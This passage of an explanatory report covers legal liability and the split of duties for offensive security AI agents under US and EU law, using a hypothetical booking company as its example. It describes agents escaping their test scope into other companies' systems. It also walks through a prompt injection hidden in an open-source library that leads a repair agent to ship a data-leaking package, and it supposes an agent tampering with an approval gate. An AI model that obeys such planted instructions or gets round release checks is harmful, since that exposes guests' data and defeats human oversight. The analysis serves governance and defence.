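In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The search broke his department's rules, but his job entitled him to use the database. The offence requires someone to access a part of the computer that is off limits to them. An attacker agent that misuses data its test account can read may therefore cause serious harm without anyone committing this offence. If it finds another company's password and logs in, the access is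 plainly unauthorised.

Criminal liability is harder to determine because both statutes depend on a person's state of mind. An employee who names a competitor's website as the target knows what the agent will do and does not have the competitor's consent. An employee who authorises a test of the staging copy, and honestly expects the agent to stay there, has not intended to enter anyone else's system. The agent's reasoning may show that it recognised the boundary, but a prosecutor cannot charge the agent because it is not a person.

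The employee's position changes after the first escape. If the security team sees the attacker agent logging in to the payment provider and lets the test continue, it can no longer say it did not know. It is uncertain how courts will treat knowledge spread across a large organisation, as it seems to have been at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. SC Media reports that Alabama's attorney general has opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI.

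A victim can sue without waiting for a criminal case. The payment provider could sue for negligence or breach of contract, and the American statute also allows some civil claims. In a negligence claim, the provider would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss the law recognises, but not that anyone intended the break-in.

### Liability for a defective product

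Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, a person harmed by a product may not have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused certain kinds of damage. Software counts as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

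The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the manufacturer had integrated or connected the component and it made the whole product defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then argue about how to share the cost. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

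Suppose a security vendor sells a mixed-role system built on another company's model. The vendor is the manufacturer, and the model may be a component. If the model ignores a documented stop command, the component may be defective. If the vendor passes the attacker agent's free text directly to the deployment agent, the fault lies in the vendor's design, and the model's developer can use the defence.

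The booking company's case is less clear, because it sells booking software and uses agents to maintain it. As the software's manufacturer, it is responsible for a defective release whether a person or an agent wrote the patch. The repair agent is more like a factory tool than a part of the product, so a guest might struggle to argue that the agent's model is a component.

The directive also covers only some victims and losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data they do not use for work. A payment provider could not use it to recover the cost of an intrusion. A guest whose invoice leaked could not use it to claim for the loss of privacy alone, although the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives them a separate right to compensation.

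If a claimant shows that the case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A company without logs may therefore be unable to rebut the presumption.

### Suppliers' duties under the AI Act

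Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides regulatory duties among companies in a supply chain, but mainly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or essential services. A company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider and supply the information it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

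The article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This requirement does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose AI models.

These duties do not apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

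Article 25 would probably not apply to the booking company even then. Testing and repairing hotel software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the preamble excludes components used solely for cyber security from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The company could still copy the written agreement into its contract with the model provider. It would need to know which safeguards are active, how the provider will announce changes to the model and how soon it will report incidents.

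Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents without delay, according to Diario TI. These duties apply whether or not a customer's system is high-risk.

### The developer, the integrator and the operator

Three kinds of organisation can influence what an offensive agent does. The developer trains the model, the integrator connects models and tools into a system, and the operator runs the system and chooses its targets. The booking company is both integrator and operator because it built its own system and runs it. If it had bought a finished product, the vendor would have done most of the integration.

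The case for holding the developer responsible is that it has seen how the model behaves in thousands of tests and it alone can change the training. If a model tends to treat a blocked request as an obstacle to get around, every customer gets a model with that tendency, and the developer can correct it for all of them at once. A developer that had to pay for the damage would also have a stronger reason to hold back a model until it was safer.

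But the developer can't see most customers' networks and doesn't choose the targets. Making it pay for every intrusion would encourage it to make its models refuse all security work, and some models already refused when Hugging Face needed help. An attack can also cause harm without any fault in the model. An agent that follows its instructions exactly will break into the wrong server if an employee gives it the wrong address.

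The integrator decides whether one agent's report can make another agent act. Connections between agents can create a confused deputy, in which an agent is tricked into misusing its authority, and can let agents with narrow permissions combine their powers. The developer and ordinary employees may not understand these connections, which are also easier to change than a model. The integrator's best defence is that customers alter the system after delivery. For example, an integrator might require a person to approve each release, and the customer might then switch off the approval step to save time.

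The operator benefits from the attack, can stop the test, and is the only party that can get the target's consent. It is also often the only party that a harmed outsider can identify, which is a practical reason to let victims claim from the operator first. However, a small operator may be unable to inspect a vendor's sandbox or a developer's model, and would then pay for faults it could not see or fix.

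The most workable arrangement gives each duty to the party that can carry it out, without making the victim work out which party in the chain failed. The operator answers to the people its agent has harmed, and uses its contracts to recover money from a supplier that failed in a specific duty. Some losses will still go unrecovered if the operator has no money or the supplier's contract excludes liability. Insurance could cover part of these losses, but an insurer would need the same logs as the other parties.

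### Duties at the booking company

The company should name a person for each duty before the first test. Naming only "the security team" is not specific enough, because an alert sent to a whole team can easily go unhandled.

| Who | Duty | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Disclose known failures and changes to safeguards, and report incidents promptly | Documentation and notices |
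| Managing director | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before tests start or resume | Signed decision |
| Head of security, who owns the attacker agent | List the targets, and get consent from everyone who controls them | Target list and written consents |
| Platform engineer, who owns the orchestrator, gate and findings store | Keep the attacker agent's free text away from other agents, and test the sandbox and shutdown | Settings and test results |
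| Head of development, who owns the triage and repair agents | Confirm findings independently, and test every patch | Replay and test results |
| Release manager, who owns the deployment agent | Review the whole change, then approve or refuse it | Copy of the screen, decision and digest |
| On-call responder | Stop agents after a serious alert, preserve evidence and warn affected parties | Times of alerts, actions and notices |

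The responder should be able to stop a test without asking the head of security. Diario TI argues that a team trying to measure a model's full abilities should not be the only one deciding whether a risky connection stays open. The booking company's head of security has the same conflict of interest, because they want the attacker agent to find as many flaws as possible.

### When a contaminated finding reaches production

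Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in an open-source library to install a certain logging package with any repair to invoice permissions. The attacker agent reads the library, finds the real invoice flaw and copies the instruction into its notes. The triage agent replays the exploit and confirms that it works. Because of a wrong setting, the orchestrator forwards the notes along with the confirmed finding to the repair agent, which adds both the missing permission check and the package. The tests pass, the release manager approves "Fix invoice permissions" and the deployment agent releases the new version. The package starts sending guests' details to the outsider.

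Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the attacker agent would probably be at fault for copying the sentence. The deployment agent carried out the harmful release, but it did what its instructions required. Replacing the attacker agent's model might reduce the chance of a repeat, but another model could make the same mistake. The replay confirmed the flaw but did not involve the notes, so it offered no protection.

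Within the company, the platform engineer was responsible for keeping those notes from the repair agent. The release manager's responsibility depends on what the screen showed. If it listed the new package, the manager should have asked why a permissions fix needed it. If it showed only the title, the manager could not have reviewed the whole change, and whoever designed the screen is at fault. The records should show which happened, if the company kept a copy of the screen as well as the manager's approval click.

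The case also shows that the table made nobody responsible for approving new packages. The company should give that duty to the head of development and have the gate block any patch that adds a package without that person's approval.

The outsider has the clearest criminal liability because they deliberately caused unauthorised access, but the police may never find them. The company still has to deal with the hotels and their guests. It probably handles guests' details on the hotels' behalf. If so, the GDPR requires it to tell the hotels about the breach without undue delay. The hotels normally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put guests at risk. The guests may also have claims under the GDPR.

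A product liability claim would need a different kind of damage. If the package also destroyed guests' personal files, the guests could claim for that loss, and the outsider's part in the attack would not reduce the company's liability to them. The company would have a weak case against the model provider unless the provider had broken a specific promise or failed to disclose a known fault. The directive would generally not cover an unpaid developer whose library the outsider had altered, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

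Under the American definition, this counts as an instructed action because of the hidden sentence, so the company would record a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident with the injection as its primary cause. If the attacker agent had tampered with the approval gate on its own initiative to get the package released, the same leak could have been a control incident. The responder may not know for days which kind of incident it was. In either case, the first steps are to withdraw the release, block the package's connection, revoke any credentials it could have read, and warn the hotels.
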